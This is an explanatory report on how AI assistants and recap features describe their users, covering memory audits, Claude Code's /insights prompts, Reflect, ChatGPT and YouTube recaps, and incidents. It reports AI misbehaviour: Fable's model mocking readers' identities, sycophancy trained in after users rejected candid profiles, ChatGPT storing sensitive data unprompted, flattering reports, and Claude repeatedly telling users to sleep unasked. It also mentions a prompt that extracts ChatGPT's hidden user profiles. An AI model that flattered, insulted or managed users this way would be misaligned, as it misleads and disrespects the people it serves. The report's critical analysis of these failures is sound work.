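| Mental health and cancer | 23.1% (9 of 39) |
| Other conditions | 11.6% (383 of 3,316) |
| None | 10.7% (22 of 206) |
| Cancer | 9.9% (37 of 375) |

The respondents volunteered while logged in to the national patient portal, so these rates may not hold for all patients. The survey may have missed people who stopped reading their records after a bad experience, and people with a complaint may have been especially keen to answer.

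The Finnish survey also asked whether people had *ever* felt offended, and many will have read several notes, so the rate for a single note must be lower. But if each monthly recap offended a random 1% of its readers, about 11% of users would be offended at least once in a year.

Errors are the most straightforward cause of offense. When a note has the wrong diagnosis, its wording matters less than the facts. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* cites a survey of more than 22,000 US patients in which about one in five had found an error, and 40% of those considered it serious. In *Patient Experiences With Full Electronic Access to Health Records and Clinical Notes*, a study of US veterans, one patient said of a mistaken note, "It was like not even me." The doctor corrected it, and the patient later checked that the correction was there. Users of an assistant should likewise be able to get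 errors in their memory profile corrected and check the corrections.

A label can offend even when it refers to a real incident. Another veteran left an eye appointment after the optometrist refused to deal with their glasses, and later found the word "hostile" in the notes. The veteran felt "a wall" there afterward. A note saying that the patient had left would have been accurate, and it would have let other readers wonder why.

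Small choices of wording can convey disrespect and disbelief. A doctor who writes that a patient "claims" to be in pain seems to doubt it. An assistant would convey similar doubt if it wrote, "You say these projects matter to you, but 16 of them are unfinished." Both halves are true, but "you say" and "but" together imply that the user doesn't mean it.

Simola and colleagues found that patients also objected to information they considered unnecessary, a problem that accuracy and gentle wording can't fix. People who had received mental health care mentioned unnecessary information, professionals' opinions and word choice more often than others did. Doctors sometimes have a legal duty to record things that will upset a patient, but an assistant rarely does, so its recap of a user's projects can leave out the breakup they mentioned in March.

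A quarter of these mental health patients had felt offended, while Finn and Tonsager's students generally felt better after hearing about their problems. These results are compatible, because the students' result is an average change after a single meeting and the patients' result counts anyone who was ever offended. It probably also matters that the students had asked questions and could dispute the answers, while the patients were reading what a professional had already decided to write.

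Hiding the notes wouldn't be a good solution, because patients who read them feel more involved in their care and better informed about it, according to the same research on open notes. Most patients in both surveys had not been offended.

### Reading a profile that software wrote

Jeffrey Warshaw and colleagues studied people's reactions to automated personality profiles in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015). Their system analyzed the words in a person's social media posts to estimate their personality traits and values, such as how outgoing they were or how much excitement motivated them. The study had 18 volunteers, according to Good Times, a newspaper in Santa Cruz, California.

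Participants tended to find the portraits accurate, sometimes uncomfortably so, and were wary of sharing them. Interviews with 18 people are a good way to discover such worries but can't show how common they are. The participants' sense of accuracy also doesn't show that the system worked, since Forer's students felt the same about a sketch taken from an astrology book. The unease is more informative, because Forer's sketch mostly amused people once they knew where it came from. A portrait based on someone's own posts may feel like surveillance even when it is wrong.

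People may also change their minds to agree with the software. Victoria Hollis and colleagues (2018) found in *On Being Told How We Feel* that a system's account of people's emotions, supposedly based on sensor data, influenced how those people judged their own feelings. Some deferred to the system because they assumed a sensor was more objective than they were.

A description can change how people rate themselves even when it isn't based on sensor data. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment in which students read an astrological profile and then filled out a personality questionnaire. Students whose profile said they were dominant and liked change rated themselves higher on these qualities than students whose profile said the opposite. It isn't clear whether their behavior changed too.

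A user's approval is even weaker evidence that a description is accurate when the user defers to the assistant. If a user reads "you often move on before a project is finished" and agrees, they may be reporting what they already thought or what the assistant has just persuaded them to think. A developer could separate the two by asking users to describe the three months themselves before showing them the recap. Users in a low mood may need particular care, because a confident description of how they feel could make them feel worse.

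### Comparing stored memories with the chats

None of these studies checked an assistant's descriptions against a full record of what the user had said. Dash and colleagues did this in their study of ChatGPT memories and found that most entries were faithful to the chats, although 96% of them were saved without a detectable request from the user.

It also used a model to check the entries for sensitive information, as defined in European data-protection law. The model judged that 28% of the entries contained personal data, such as a name or details of someone's finances, and 7% of the entries fell into a separate legal category for especially sensitive subjects, including health, religion and sexual orientation. Of the 65 people with entries, 35 had at least one of these. Health was by far the most common subject.

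OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information unless the user asked. But only 84 entries of any kind followed a detectable request, so at least 67 of the 151 especially sensitive entries did not.

The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", which would miss a user who typed "from now on, call me Sam". The true share of unprompted entries may therefore be somewhat below 96%. The classification of personal data is also rough. On a sample of 100 entries, two of the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74%.

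The measures of faithfulness have a bigger limitation. Dash and colleagues describe 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users said, but that figure is based only on matching words. If a user types "my sister never finishes projects" and the assistant stores "User never finishes projects", three of the entry's four words match, but it describes the wrong person. The second model's judgments are better suited to catching this kind of error.

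Even a perfect paraphrase can mislead if it preserves a passing complaint. The researchers compared the entries with the messages but didn't ask the 65 people whether they recognized themselves in the entries. The data also came from a version of ChatGPT that saved memories one at a time. OpenAI's newer process combines many chats, which could correct the impression left by a passing complaint or strengthen it.

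Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewords questions to reveal less about the person asking. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on about 36 questions, a model rated nearly all the reworded versions as more private. But the tool makes users responsible for preventing descriptions they never asked for, and an assistant can give better advice when the question makes clear who has the problem.

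### Combining trials, surveys and audits

A randomized trial can show that a description caused a change, but the average result can hide harm to some users. If a recap raises the mood of 90% of users by half a point on a five-point scale and lowers the mood of the other 10% by two points, the average still rises by a quarter of a point. A survey like Fernández's would find the unhappy 10% and could include a question about which sentence upset them, but it couldn't show whether they would have been just as unhappy without the recap. An audit of the recap against the chats wouldn't reveal that they were unhappy.

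The methods work better in sequence. A developer could begin with an audit, removing every statement that the record doesn't support. It could then remove project names and dates, since users could recognize their own recap from a mention of their invoicing tool, and test whether the remaining descriptions are specific by asking each user to pick out their own recap from a pair. If at least 60 of 100 users chose correctly, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since guessing does that well only about 3% of the time. The developer would need permission to show one user's recap to another, or it could write realistic fake ones.

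Only descriptions that pass both checks are worth testing in a randomized trial. One group should get a generic but harmless recap, which would provide the Barnum comparison that studies of therapeutic assessment lacked. Users would have to agree beforehand that they might receive one. The developer could measure users' mood and progress on projects, and ask whether anything in the recap had offended them. If the generic version cheered people up just as much, the personal one would need some other benefit, such as getting the client's project finished.

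## What current recaps and usage reports tell their users

Companies that offer recaps and usage reports publish little about tests like these. Their announcements and help pages describe which data a report uses and what kinds of statements it contains, and a developer has published the prompts used to generate one such report. None of these documents gives an accuracy rate or data on how a report affected its readers, but they show what each design lets a model claim about a user and on what evidence.

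### How Claude Code builds a report on a programmer

The /insights command in Claude Code generates a report on how a person works with the tool. In February 2026, the developer Rob Zolkos published an account of its prompts, which Anthropic may have changed since. On this account, the command works in four steps:

1. Software collects the logs of the user's sessions and filters out those that would reveal little about the user, such as very short ones.
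2. A model reads each remaining session and labels the user's goals, how satisfied the user was, and what went wrong. The prompt limits it to explicit signals, such as a direct request or a reply like "perfect!" or "try again".
3. Software pools the labels into totals for all the sessions.
4. A model turns the pooled data into a narrative that addresses the user as "you".

The rule about explicit signals is probably the most useful safeguard. It should stop the model from inferring that someone was stressed because they were typing at 3 a.m. But a user who goes on to the next task without complaining still counts as probably satisfied, even though they may have given up on the last one. The user with 20 projects, who often moves on before anything is finished, could therefore appear very satisfied.

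Adding up labels across sessions can turn small labeling errors into a large error in the total. Suppose a user was dissatisfied in 10 of 200 sessions. The model correctly labels 9 of them as dissatisfied, but it also wrongly labels 5% of the other 190, or about 10 sessions. It therefore counts 19 dissatisfied sessions, nearly twice the true number, and about half of them are mistakes. Any label for something rare has this problem, and a model that writes from totals can't easily detect it.

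Accounts of the command also disagree about how much history it covers. Zolkos says it reads all of a user's session logs. Ahmed, in *Claude Code /powerup and /insights*, says it covers the last 30 days, and Starlog's *Breaking the 200-Session Ceiling* gives a limit of 200 sessions, each cut to a short summary. The three accounts may describe different versions of the command. The difference matters because "you often interrupt Claude" could describe one bad month or a whole year.

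### What the instructions about tact protect and hide

The prompts that Zolkos published include five instructions about tone and content, one of which is to avoid excessive compliments. This instruction should protect users from flattery and make the remaining praise more informative, but a model that follows it too strictly might leave out a real achievement.

The instruction doesn't always work. Claude Code for Marketers' *The command that shows you how you actually use Claude Code* quotes a report that called its reader "a prolific, high-velocity builder who uses Claude Code as a true development partner". "Prolific" implies a comparison with other people, but the command reads only this user's sessions. The description also compliments Claude Code by calling it "a true development partner".

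The same report described the user as letting Claude handle complex tasks on its own but "not afraid to course-correct firmly". By itself, this resembles the Barnum statements that cover both possibilities, since most people who use a programming agent sometimes leave it alone and sometimes interrupt it. But the report is much better than Forer's sketch because it also cited the moments when this user interrupted Claude, so the user can check whether "firmly" is fair.

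Another instruction is to be honest but constructive. This makes criticism easier to act on, but it biases the report toward problems that have a solution. For example, a constructive report on 16 open projects would probably suggest ways to finish them, when the honest advice might be to drop ten.

The model also has to separate Claude's faults from the user's, because otherwise a report could blame a user for bugs that Claude introduced. The line is often unclear. Suppose a user asks Claude to clean up the invoicing tool's export function, and Claude removes a file format that customers still need. Claude misunderstood the request, and the user gave too little context. If the model blames either one, it is judging a dispute between the user and Claude. It could avoid choosing by describing the event: "Claude removed the old format because the request didn't mention that customers use it."

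The fourth instruction is to leave specific statistics out of the summary. This keeps the summary short and avoids upsetting users with a bare count like "You started 20 projects and finished 4". It also removes the statements that users can check most easily. "You often interrupt Claude" could mean 6 sessions out of 200 or 60, and only 60 would justify "often". A better rule would allow one number in any sentence whose claim depends on it.

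Finally, the prompt asks for a coaching tone. Coaching directs attention to the next task, and Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback tends to help most when it does this. But a coach assumes that the person wants to improve and that the coach knows what counts as improvement. Someone who uses Claude Code for fun on Sundays may not want to become more efficient at it.

Coaching can also make a habit permanent. The report suggests additions to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. SSW, a software company, warns that these suggestions come from repetition instead of judgment and "can codify a bad habit as easily as a good one". For example, a user might repeatedly tell Claude to skip the tests during a rushed week. If the report then suggested a standing instruction to skip tests and the user accepted it, the instruction would apply to every later project.

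### Reflect and its four skills

In July 2026, Anthropic released a beta of Reflect, a report for ordinary chats. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), it summarizes a person's topics, habits and types of task over the past 1, 3, 6 or 12 months and shows when they use Claude most. Users can also set quiet hours or schedule a reminder to take a break.

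Reflect sometimes gives users a question to answer, such as what they would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude were faster, instead of a description of their behavior. These questions may be the safest part of the report because users supply the description.

The riskier part describes the user's activity under four headings:

- Delegation is setting goals and deciding whether and how to use AI.
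- Description is explaining those goals well enough to get useful results.
- Discernment is judging accurately how useful the results are.
- Diligence is taking responsibility for what one does with AI.

Anthropic gives two examples of what a user might read: that they often rework email drafts in their own voice, and that they delegate tasks only after settling the strategy themselves. Both are favorable pattern statements, but the chats may not support them. If someone copies a draft into their email program and rewrites it there, the new version never appears in the chat. A strategy they settled elsewhere may not appear either. A model could infer one from a detailed request, but "only after" is a strong claim about something that happened outside the chat.

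Discernment and diligence are especially hard to see in a chat. A user who types "are you sure?" after every answer but never checks anything would leave more evidence of discernment than one who checks every figure against the original spreadsheet without telling Claude. The word "diligence" also carries moral approval, so even a mild suggestion under that heading could imply that the user has been careless.

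Anthropic has a potential conflict of interest in grading how people use Claude. It chose the four skills, Claude applies them, and the company earns money when people find more uses for Claude. One of its example suggestions is to start a Project, a Claude feature that saves users from explaining the same context again. That could be good advice, but it also gives the user another reason to stay with Claude.

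Some of the design works against this interest. Quiet hours and break reminders could reduce use, and Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* points out that the feature has Claude help people decide when not to use Claude. The harder problem is that Claude's record contains only what people did with Claude. If someone wrote their best report of the year without help, Reflect can't compare it with the ones Claude drafted, and the user would need that comparison to decide how much to delegate.

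Like the monthly recap, Reflect excludes incognito chats and any conversation connected to a health integration. It also excludes the underlying files from connected tools, but Claude's summary of someone's inbox can still appear. Other sensitive conversations may appear "only at a high level". Anthropic developed this approach with experts from a program at the MIT Media Lab, the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, and the Family Online Safety Institute. Their involvement is a good sign, but the announcement doesn't include their recommendations or any test of the result.

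A broad summary leaves out details, but as Axios notes, it can still reveal a sensitive pattern. "You often discussed relationships late at night" names nobody, yet a partner who glanced at the screen could learn a great deal from it. Vague summaries can also mislead. A user who asked about divorce law for a friend might object to the description "personal and family matters" but find no specific detail to correct.

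The information in Reflect stays there, and Anthropic doesn't use it for any other purpose. So if Reflect wrongly describes someone as hesitant to delegate, that mistake shouldn't affect Claude's advice months later, whereas an error in a memory profile could.

### Archetypes and awards in ChatGPT

OpenAI released Your Year with ChatGPT in December 2025, more as entertainment than coaching. According to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT Wraps Up 2025 With a Personalized Year‑in‑Review Experience*, users got the main themes of their conversations, figures on how often and when they chatted, and a description of their chat style. They also got an archetype, an award, a short poem, a piece of pixel art and some light predictions for 2026.

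The archetype assigned each user a kind of person based directly on which topics they used ChatGPT for most. A nurse who used ChatGPT mostly to fix a club's website might get an archetype about building things, even if the nurse found the work tedious and would never do it again. An award is more specific in principle, since people usually win awards for something they did. But an award has to celebrate something, so the 16 open projects don't naturally fit.

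According to OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the recap was optional and didn't open by itself. It drew on saved memories and past chats, and users had to switch both on. OpenAI prepared some screens ahead of time but generated most of the recap when a user opened it. The recap left out Temporary Chats and wasn't available on Team, Enterprise or Education accounts. Excluding those accounts matters for dignity because it makes an employer less likely to see the archetype a model gave an employee.

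OpenAI relied on having trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details, such as health information, unless a user asks. This is weak protection, because Dash and colleagues found many sensitive entries in ChatGPT's memories. The recap also used chat history, which contains whatever people typed, even if ChatGPT didn't save it as a memory.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have released a 2026 recap by early December. In September, its help page still described only the 2025 one. TGRT Haber's *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın* (2026), a Turkish news report from December 6, describes people making their own by pasting in a prompt that asks ChatGPT for their interests, frequent topics, goals and milestones of the year. OpenAI could still release an official one, since the first came out three days before Christmas.

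Users who write their own prompt can ask for criticism, rule out archetypes, or require a quotation from a chat to support every statement. They would still need to check the quotations.

### YouTube's personality types

YouTube's annual recap turns a log into a description of the user, as an AI assistant does when it describes a user's behavior. The first edition, in December 2025, gave viewers one of 14 personality types, from the Adventurer to the Wonder Seeker. All 14 are favorable, so even a viewer who watched only arguments all year would get a favorable description.

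YouTube published two descriptions of each type, and comparing them shows how easily a description of someone's viewing can become a claim about their social life. On its help page, YouTube describes the Connector as drawn to content that "sparks conversation and builds community", which describes what someone watches and adds a motive. In a blog post, YouTube tells the same viewer, "You're the glue of your friend group". A watch history has no information about the viewer's friends, and a person can watch many videos about community because they are lonely.

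The blog post also gives the share of users who got each type. Sunshiners made up 30%, Wonder Seekers 19% and Connectors 14%, while Philosophers and Trailblazers made up 0.1% each. Based on the full list, two random viewers had about a 17% chance of having the same type. So most people learned little specific to themselves from the card, though publishing the shares at least let them find this out.

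YouTube ran nine rounds of feedback and more than 50 concept tests on the cards before releasing them. Tests like these can show whether people enjoy a card, but not whether they could pick their own type from a list.

Employees can read every sentence on a fixed list before any user does. They can't do that when a model writes new text for each person, as the book app Fable learned from its reader summaries. But a fixed list of 14 sentences has to fit everyone who uses YouTube. YouTube's *Made for you, by you*, the post that launched the recap, opens by telling viewers "You aren't just one thing", but the personality card gave each of them a single type.

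### Labels for a year instead of a person

The 2026 edition of YouTube Recap, released on December 1, has 13 cards. Simons (2026), in *The 2026 YouTube and YouTube Music Recaps are here*, lists top channels, the main topics of particular months, favorite topics by time of day, and a badge for viewers among a creator's top 5,000 fans. Most of these are observations or close to it. Coverage of this edition doesn't mention a personality card.

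YouTube's sample recap still uses some labels, marking 2024 with a flame for exploration, 2025 with a star for focus and 2026 with a trophy for creativity, according to GeekRadar's *YouTube Recap can look back six years* (2026). These are as favorable as the personality types, but each describes a single year, so unlike "you are an Adventurer," it implies that the next year could be different. An assistant could similarly tell the user with 20 projects, "This was a quarter of starting things," which is accurate and allows for the user to spend another quarter finishing them.

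Even with a date on its labels, a recap can accurately describe an account's activity and still be wrong about the account's owner. GeekRadar points out that a winter of furniture-repair videos might belong to someone who was trying to fix one wobbly chair. If a family watches a shared television under one person's profile, that person's recap can include the whole family's viewing. It also leaves out anything the person watched on a second account or in Incognito mode.

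The new recap also includes a quiz in which viewers answer three questions about what they watched, and then YouTube shows them the answers. This gets viewers to commit to their own account of the year before they read the recap's.

### The designs side by side

The table shows the highest rung that each product reaches on the ladder from observation to diagnostic label.

| Product | Data used | Highest rung | Room for criticism | Sensitive topics | Can users correct it? |
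|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code /insights | Logs of programming sessions | Trait label, such as "prolific" | Yes, with Claude's faults and the user's kept apart | Should seldom arise in programming work | They can reject the suggestions and run it again |
| Reflect | Claude chats from the past 1 to 12 months | Pattern statement, in Anthropic's examples | Some, as practical suggestions | High level only, with health-integration chats left out | The announcement describes no way to do it |
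| Your Year with ChatGPT | Saved memories and past chats | Trait label, as an archetype | Little, beyond the usage figures | Relies on ChatGPT not saving them unprompted | They can delete memories, chats or the whole recap |
| YouTube Recap | Watch history | Trait label in 2025, a label for each year in 2026 | None in the labels | Leaves out Incognito viewing | They could delete the 2025 edition but not edit it |

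None of the products appears to offer diagnoses, which is a sensible limit. Two of the three that use trait labels are recaps that people open for fun and may share with friends, so the boldest claims appear where nobody expects criticism. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep these labels flattering, because few people would post a card that criticized them.

Correction is the weakest part of all four designs. Deleting a memory from ChatGPT may change a later description, but it doesn't correct an archetype the user has already read. YouTube told viewers of the 2025 edition that they couldn't refresh or edit their recap, so someone whose children had used the television had to keep the recap as it was or delete all of it. A "this wasn't me" button next to each topic would solve most of that problem. For an assistant, the button would also need to remove the underlying entry from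 the memory profile, or the same mistake could return in the next recap.

### What users have written about them

Published reactions are mostly anecdotes from people who write about technology, so they can suggest what might go wrong but not how often. *What I Got Out of Claude Code Insights (Without Rebuilding My Workflow)* describes how a developer at the software consultancy Atomic Object tried /insights with mild skepticism and was surprised by how useful it was. The developer, who wrote that the report "held up a mirror", at least had months of work to compare it with.

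The numbers in a recap can hurt more than its labels. Android Authority's *Not going to lie, ChatGPT's new year end recap made me feel* (2025) describes a writer who felt "a bit ashamed" after learning that they were in the top one percent for messages sent. The figure was presumably accurate, and OpenAI didn't criticize the writer. But the ranking compared them with other users, and they seem to have inferred that they used ChatGPT too much. They might have felt differently if the recap had compared their use with their own use the year before.

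eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts Personalized Year-in-Review ChatGPT Experience for Users* reports that many people felt both validated and humbled by how much they had relied on ChatGPT for everything from travel plans to relationship advice. When YouTube announced its first recap, some viewers dreaded it. Harding's *Please don’t tell me that* quotes one who expected "a recap of your questionable life choices". Those viewers felt judged without any harsh wording because they already had an opinion of what they had watched.

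A recap can also fail without offending anyone. Bhargava (2025), in *The Quantified Uselessness of the AI-Generated Year in Review*, cites a recap from Riverside, a recording platform, and calls the results of such features "a celebratory pile of generative slop". The complaint was that the recap was meaningless, even if its figures were right. A recap of the 20 projects could have the same fault if it counted every start and finish and congratulated the user on a busy quarter, but didn't mention the client who was still waiting.

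## Incidents in which users objected to an AI's description

An insulting recap can drive users away within days. This happened to Fable, an app for tracking and discussing books, when its AI-generated summaries started commenting on the identities of the authors people read.

### Fable's reader summaries

At the end of 2024, the book app Fable used a language model to write each user a short description of their reading. Chris Gallello, Fable's head of product, said the feature was meant to produce a "fun sentence or two" from book descriptions, according to The New York Times' *Fable, a Book App, Makes Changes After Offensive A.I. Messages* (2025).

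Tiana Trammell, a reader in Detroit, saw her summary on December 29. It described her as a "Soulful Explorer" of Black narratives and added, "Don't forget to surface for the occasional white author, okay?" She posted a screenshot on Threads the next day, and other users shared similar summaries. Landymore's *Book App Alarmed as Its AI Starts Mocking Users for Reading Books* describes a writer whose summary called him a "diversity devotee" and asked whether he ever wanted a straight white man's perspective. Another summary said that the choices of someone who read books about people with disabilities "could earn an eye-roll from a sloth".

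Fable first tried to fix the feature. On January 2, 2025, Gallello apologized in a video and promised to add a notice that AI wrote the summaries, a way to opt out, and buttons for rating them, according to The Daily Dot's *What the actual what?*. Fable also removed the instruction to tease. Its head of community, Kimberly Marsh Allee, told Wired that the model would no longer "playfully roast" readers and would simply summarize their taste in books. By January 3, Allee had told The New York Times that Fable was removing all its AI features, including the summaries and the year-end recaps.

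Trammell had already deleted the app. She objected that opting out of future summaries or clicking a button to complain wouldn't solve the problem. She seems right, because readers can click thumbs-down only after they have read the insult, and people who have always enjoyed their summaries have no reason to opt out. Asking readers beforehand whether they wanted to be teased would have protected more of them.

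One reader suggested that Fable hire copywriters to write a limited number of summaries and approve them all before release, roughly like YouTube's fixed list of 14 personality types.

### How a reading list became a judgment

The offensive text in Trammell's screenshot appeared above reading statistics that don't seem to have bothered anyone. According to Smart Bitches, Trashy Books, these were 116 books read against a goal of 110, a 75-day streak, and an average rating of 4.7 stars.

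That text may have been based on very few books. Trammell's earlier summaries had mentioned the holidays when she was reading Christmas books, and she had finished three books by Black authors just before the new year. If the model was working only from those three, it was describing less than 3% of her yearly total. Even if her other books included many more by Black authors, a summary of those three would still have been a poor basis for telling her what was missing from her reading.

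Trammell told The New York Times that she objected to "the presumption that I do not read outside of my own race". She also objected to the implication that she should read outside it. Better data could have fixed only the first problem. Even if all 116 books had been by Black authors, "don't forget" would still have implied that she was neglecting a duty to read white ones. The summary also said that her reading left "mainstream stories gasping for air", which treats Black stories as outside the mainstream.

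If Gallello's account is complete, the model could have written all of this without information about Trammell's race. It had descriptions of books, but it addressed its joke to "you", so the joke was also about the person reading them. An assistant can therefore insult someone's identity even if its memory profile leaves out race, disability and sexual orientation.

Asking the model for a roast made this more likely. A joke about a person usually picks out something conspicuous, and a model that knows only what someone reads may joke about who wrote the books or who they are about. Friends who tease each other have some idea of what is off limits, while Fable's readers hadn't even asked for a roast. Many still liked the feature, and Trammell usually enjoyed her summaries, so removing the humor had a downside. A developer could keep the humor for users who ask to be roasted.

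Fable had filters for offensive language and topics, but they didn't stop these summaries. "Don't forget to surface for the occasional white author" contains no offensive word, so a slur filter would miss what it implies. If Fable blocked every mention of race, though, someone who had spent a year reading Black literature would get a summary that avoided the subject. A list of the three books Trammell had just finished would have been accurate without suggesting what she should read next.

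### "Has narcissistic tendencies"

In April 2025, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, described an earlier case in which users objected to what an assistant had stored about them. The original plan for the assistant's memory feature was to let users see and edit their profiles. But people were "ridiculously sensitive", Parakhin said, as quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). When users were told they had "narcissistic tendencies", they answered, "No I do not!", and the team hid the profiles.

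Parakhin reacted similarly. He recalled arguing with his team about the decision until they showed him his own profile, which he said "triggered me something awful", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves*.

The two accounts disagree about which assistant this was. Willison says Parakhin was talking about Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose chatbot was called Bing Chat. The Decoder says it was ChatGPT. The posts they quote name neither product, but other evidence points strongly to Bing:

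- Parakhin ran the Microsoft division that helped build Bing Chat before he became chief technology officer of Shopify, according to Business Insider. When he wrote "we", he most likely meant Microsoft.
- In September 2023 he promised Bing Chat users a feature he called "memory", as reported in OnMSFT's *All new memory and custom instructions coming soon to Bing Chat* (2023).
- Microsoft's *A new wave of innovation in Bing Chat and SwiftKey* announced later that month that past chats could shape answers. It mentioned a way to turn this off but no profile that users could read. Windows Latest (2024) likewise described on/off settings for chat history and personalization.
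- ChatGPT's first memory feature did the opposite of hiding its notes. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, explains that users could view the list and delete individual entries.

The Decoder also gives Parakhin's employer as Spotify instead of Shopify, which is another reason to prefer Willison's attribution. Bing Chat is easy to confuse with ChatGPT here because it used OpenAI's models and people were complaining about ChatGPT's flattery when Parakhin wrote the posts.

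Parakhin added that these reactions were the reason for "this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF", meaning that developers trained models to flatter because people couldn't bear candid descriptions of themselves. The software engineer Sean Goedecke finds this plausible. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, he argues that people who treat a chatbot as a conversation partner won't like it criticizing their personality.

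But this is one executive's recollection, and it may combine events at two companies. Parakhin was in a position to know why Microsoft hid its profiles, but if "this batch" meant the ChatGPT models that people were complaining about that week, he was explaining another company's training. OpenAI attributed the flattery in the GPT-4o update it withdrew that month to a combination of changes, including ones to memory and a training signal based on users' ratings (quoted in Willison, 2025). Hurt feelings about profiles may also have played a part, but training on what people prefer can produce flattery without them.

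It also isn't clear whether the people who saw the profiles were members of the public, testers or Microsoft employees, and Parakhin didn't say how many there were.

### Rewriting the label

The statement "has narcissistic tendencies" seems loaded, although The Decoder calls it relatively neutral. Clinicians use "narcissistic" in the name of a personality disorder, and most other people use it as an insult. Hedging with "tendencies" helps no more than hedging with "looks like" in "This looks like ADHD".

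If the assistant based this label on a user's chats about disagreements at work, it could have written, "You asked for help with 12 disagreements, and in 2 of them you asked how the other person saw it." Or it could have described the pattern, "You usually ask for help making your own case." Either description could still hurt, but the user could check it and wouldn't have to argue about having a disorder.

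Unlike these versions, a label connects separate events, and a user who keeps falling out with colleagues might benefit from seeing the connection. Someone who reads only the count might dismiss it as trivial. If the label is right, the gentler version could delay a useful conversation with a therapist.

The chats don't establish that connection, though. People may bring an assistant the arguments they want to win and settle the others in person. The assistant also hears only one side of each dispute, so it can't tell whether the user was being selfish or had an unreasonable boss. The rewording mainly removes a conclusion that the assistant had no good evidence for.

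If the user asks why they keep falling out with people, the assistant can go further without diagnosing them. It could point out that they rarely ask about the other person's view, then suggest doing so in the next disagreement.

Goedecke asked OpenAI's o3 model, which had access to memory, for genuine criticism of his personality. He wasn't impressed, because most of the criticism was about how he used AI, such as demanding rewordings or abruptly changing the subject. But a chat history may not support much more than that.

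The label isn't much use to the model either. An assistant that stores "has narcissistic tendencies" might discount the user's next complaint about a boss, even if the boss is at fault. A note such as "Ask what the other person said before drafting a reply" would improve the advice without judging the user, and there would be little reason to hide it.

### Should assistants hide their profiles?

The main argument for hiding a profile is that it spares people's feelings. A user who opens a settings page to change their time zone could otherwise find a personality assessment they didn't ask for, and the stigma experiments give some reason to worry about clinical labels. Hidden notes might also be more candid, and so more useful to the model, just as doctors may write more frankly when they don't expect the patient to read their notes.

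But the assistant still uses a hidden description, so the user can't correct it and may never learn why the assistant keeps taking the other side in their disputes. The developer also loses a source of corrections. Parakhin took the reply "No I do not!" as a sign that people were too sensitive, but it could equally have meant that the profile was wrong.

The user's denial does little to show whether the label is accurate, because someone with narcissistic tendencies would probably deny having them, as would nearly everyone else. Developers would have to check the label against the chats, which they could do before showing it to anyone.

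ChatGPT later kept hidden profiles of users. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces a prompt that Willison had published for extracting them. The prompt asked ChatGPT to print, word for word, everything under headings such as "Helpful User Insights". It worked only for paying users who had let ChatGPT use their chat history, and people who hadn't seen the prompt were unlikely to guess the headings.

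Users can now highlight and correct passages in a summary of ChatGPT's memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. But the summary may omit details that are "unsuitable for the summary", and the page doesn't define "unsuitable". The word might cover descriptions that would upset the user, in which case the entries most in need of correction could stay hidden, or it might just as easily cover trivia.

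Another option, "Don't mention this again", reduces future references to something without deleting its source. This would suit a user who is tired of hearing about a breakup, but it is less suitable for a false description because the chat that led to the mistake is still there. According to Columbia Journalism Review, researchers have found that users have less control over what chatbots store about them than companies promised.

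A better rule might be that an assistant shouldn't store any description of a user that its developer would be unwilling to show that user. This would rule out some candid notes, but many could be reworded as instructions. For example, "Gets upset when corrected" could become "explain the reason for each correction". The assistant could show the instructions first and the evidence for them when the user asks, so that users could change a setting without reading an analysis of their character.

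### When Claude told people to go to sleep

In 2026, users complained that Claude kept telling them to go to bed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that hundreds of people on Reddit had described this over several months. Claude told one of them, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…"

Some users found Claude's reminders to sleep thoughtful, but others were annoyed, partly because Claude often had the time wrong. One user said Claude often told them to rest at about 8:30 in the morning. Noqta's *Anthropic Explains Why Claude Keeps Telling Users to Go to Sleep* (2026) adds that Claude also told people to drink water and take breaks, sometimes after a short coding session in the afternoon.

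The instruction "Go to sleep" implies a description of the user. It assumes that it is night, that the user is tired, and that they would be better off stopping now. A clock would let the AI check only the first assumption. A nurse on night shifts may be wide awake at 2 a.m., and the user with 20 projects may be exhausted but have to finish the invoicing tool for a client by morning.

The remark can be patronizing even when the guess is right. Most adults awake at 2 a.m. know they could go to bed, and someone who has ignored the suggestion twice has presumably decided against it. In Brown and Levinson's terms, the remark threatens the user's negative face, the wish not to be imposed on, and a kind tone doesn't help much when the user objects to being managed.

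A break reminder in Anthropic's Reflect could use almost the same words as Claude's remark, but the user has chosen to receive the reminder and set its time. Without such a request, an assistant could wait until the user mentions how they are doing. If someone writes, "I've been up since five and I keep making mistakes," the assistant can reasonably suggest that they stop for the night.

The cause is uncertain. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behavior a "character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. Noqta links it to a built-in instruction about wellbeing, while Quiroz-Gutierrez doubts that Anthropic intended it as a wellbeing feature. Outside experts suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from its training data, following hidden instructions, or wrapping up because a conversation had become too long for it to handle. The last two would need different fixes,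 so a developer would have to find the cause before deciding what to change.

### Why complaints can't be turned into rates

One authentic screenshot is enough to show that a failure can happen. Trammell's also preserved the exact wording, and she identified two separate problems when she explained why it hurt. Parakhin's story is less informative because it includes neither the profiles nor the chats they were based on.

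None of these reports shows how common the failures were. Fable said that two users had received unacceptable summaries, but the published examples seem to come from at least three people, and others may have deleted theirs without telling anyone. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, groups four reports under the Fable incident, but they all describe the same events and don't show how many readers were affected. Hundreds of complaints about Claude are also hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations took place.

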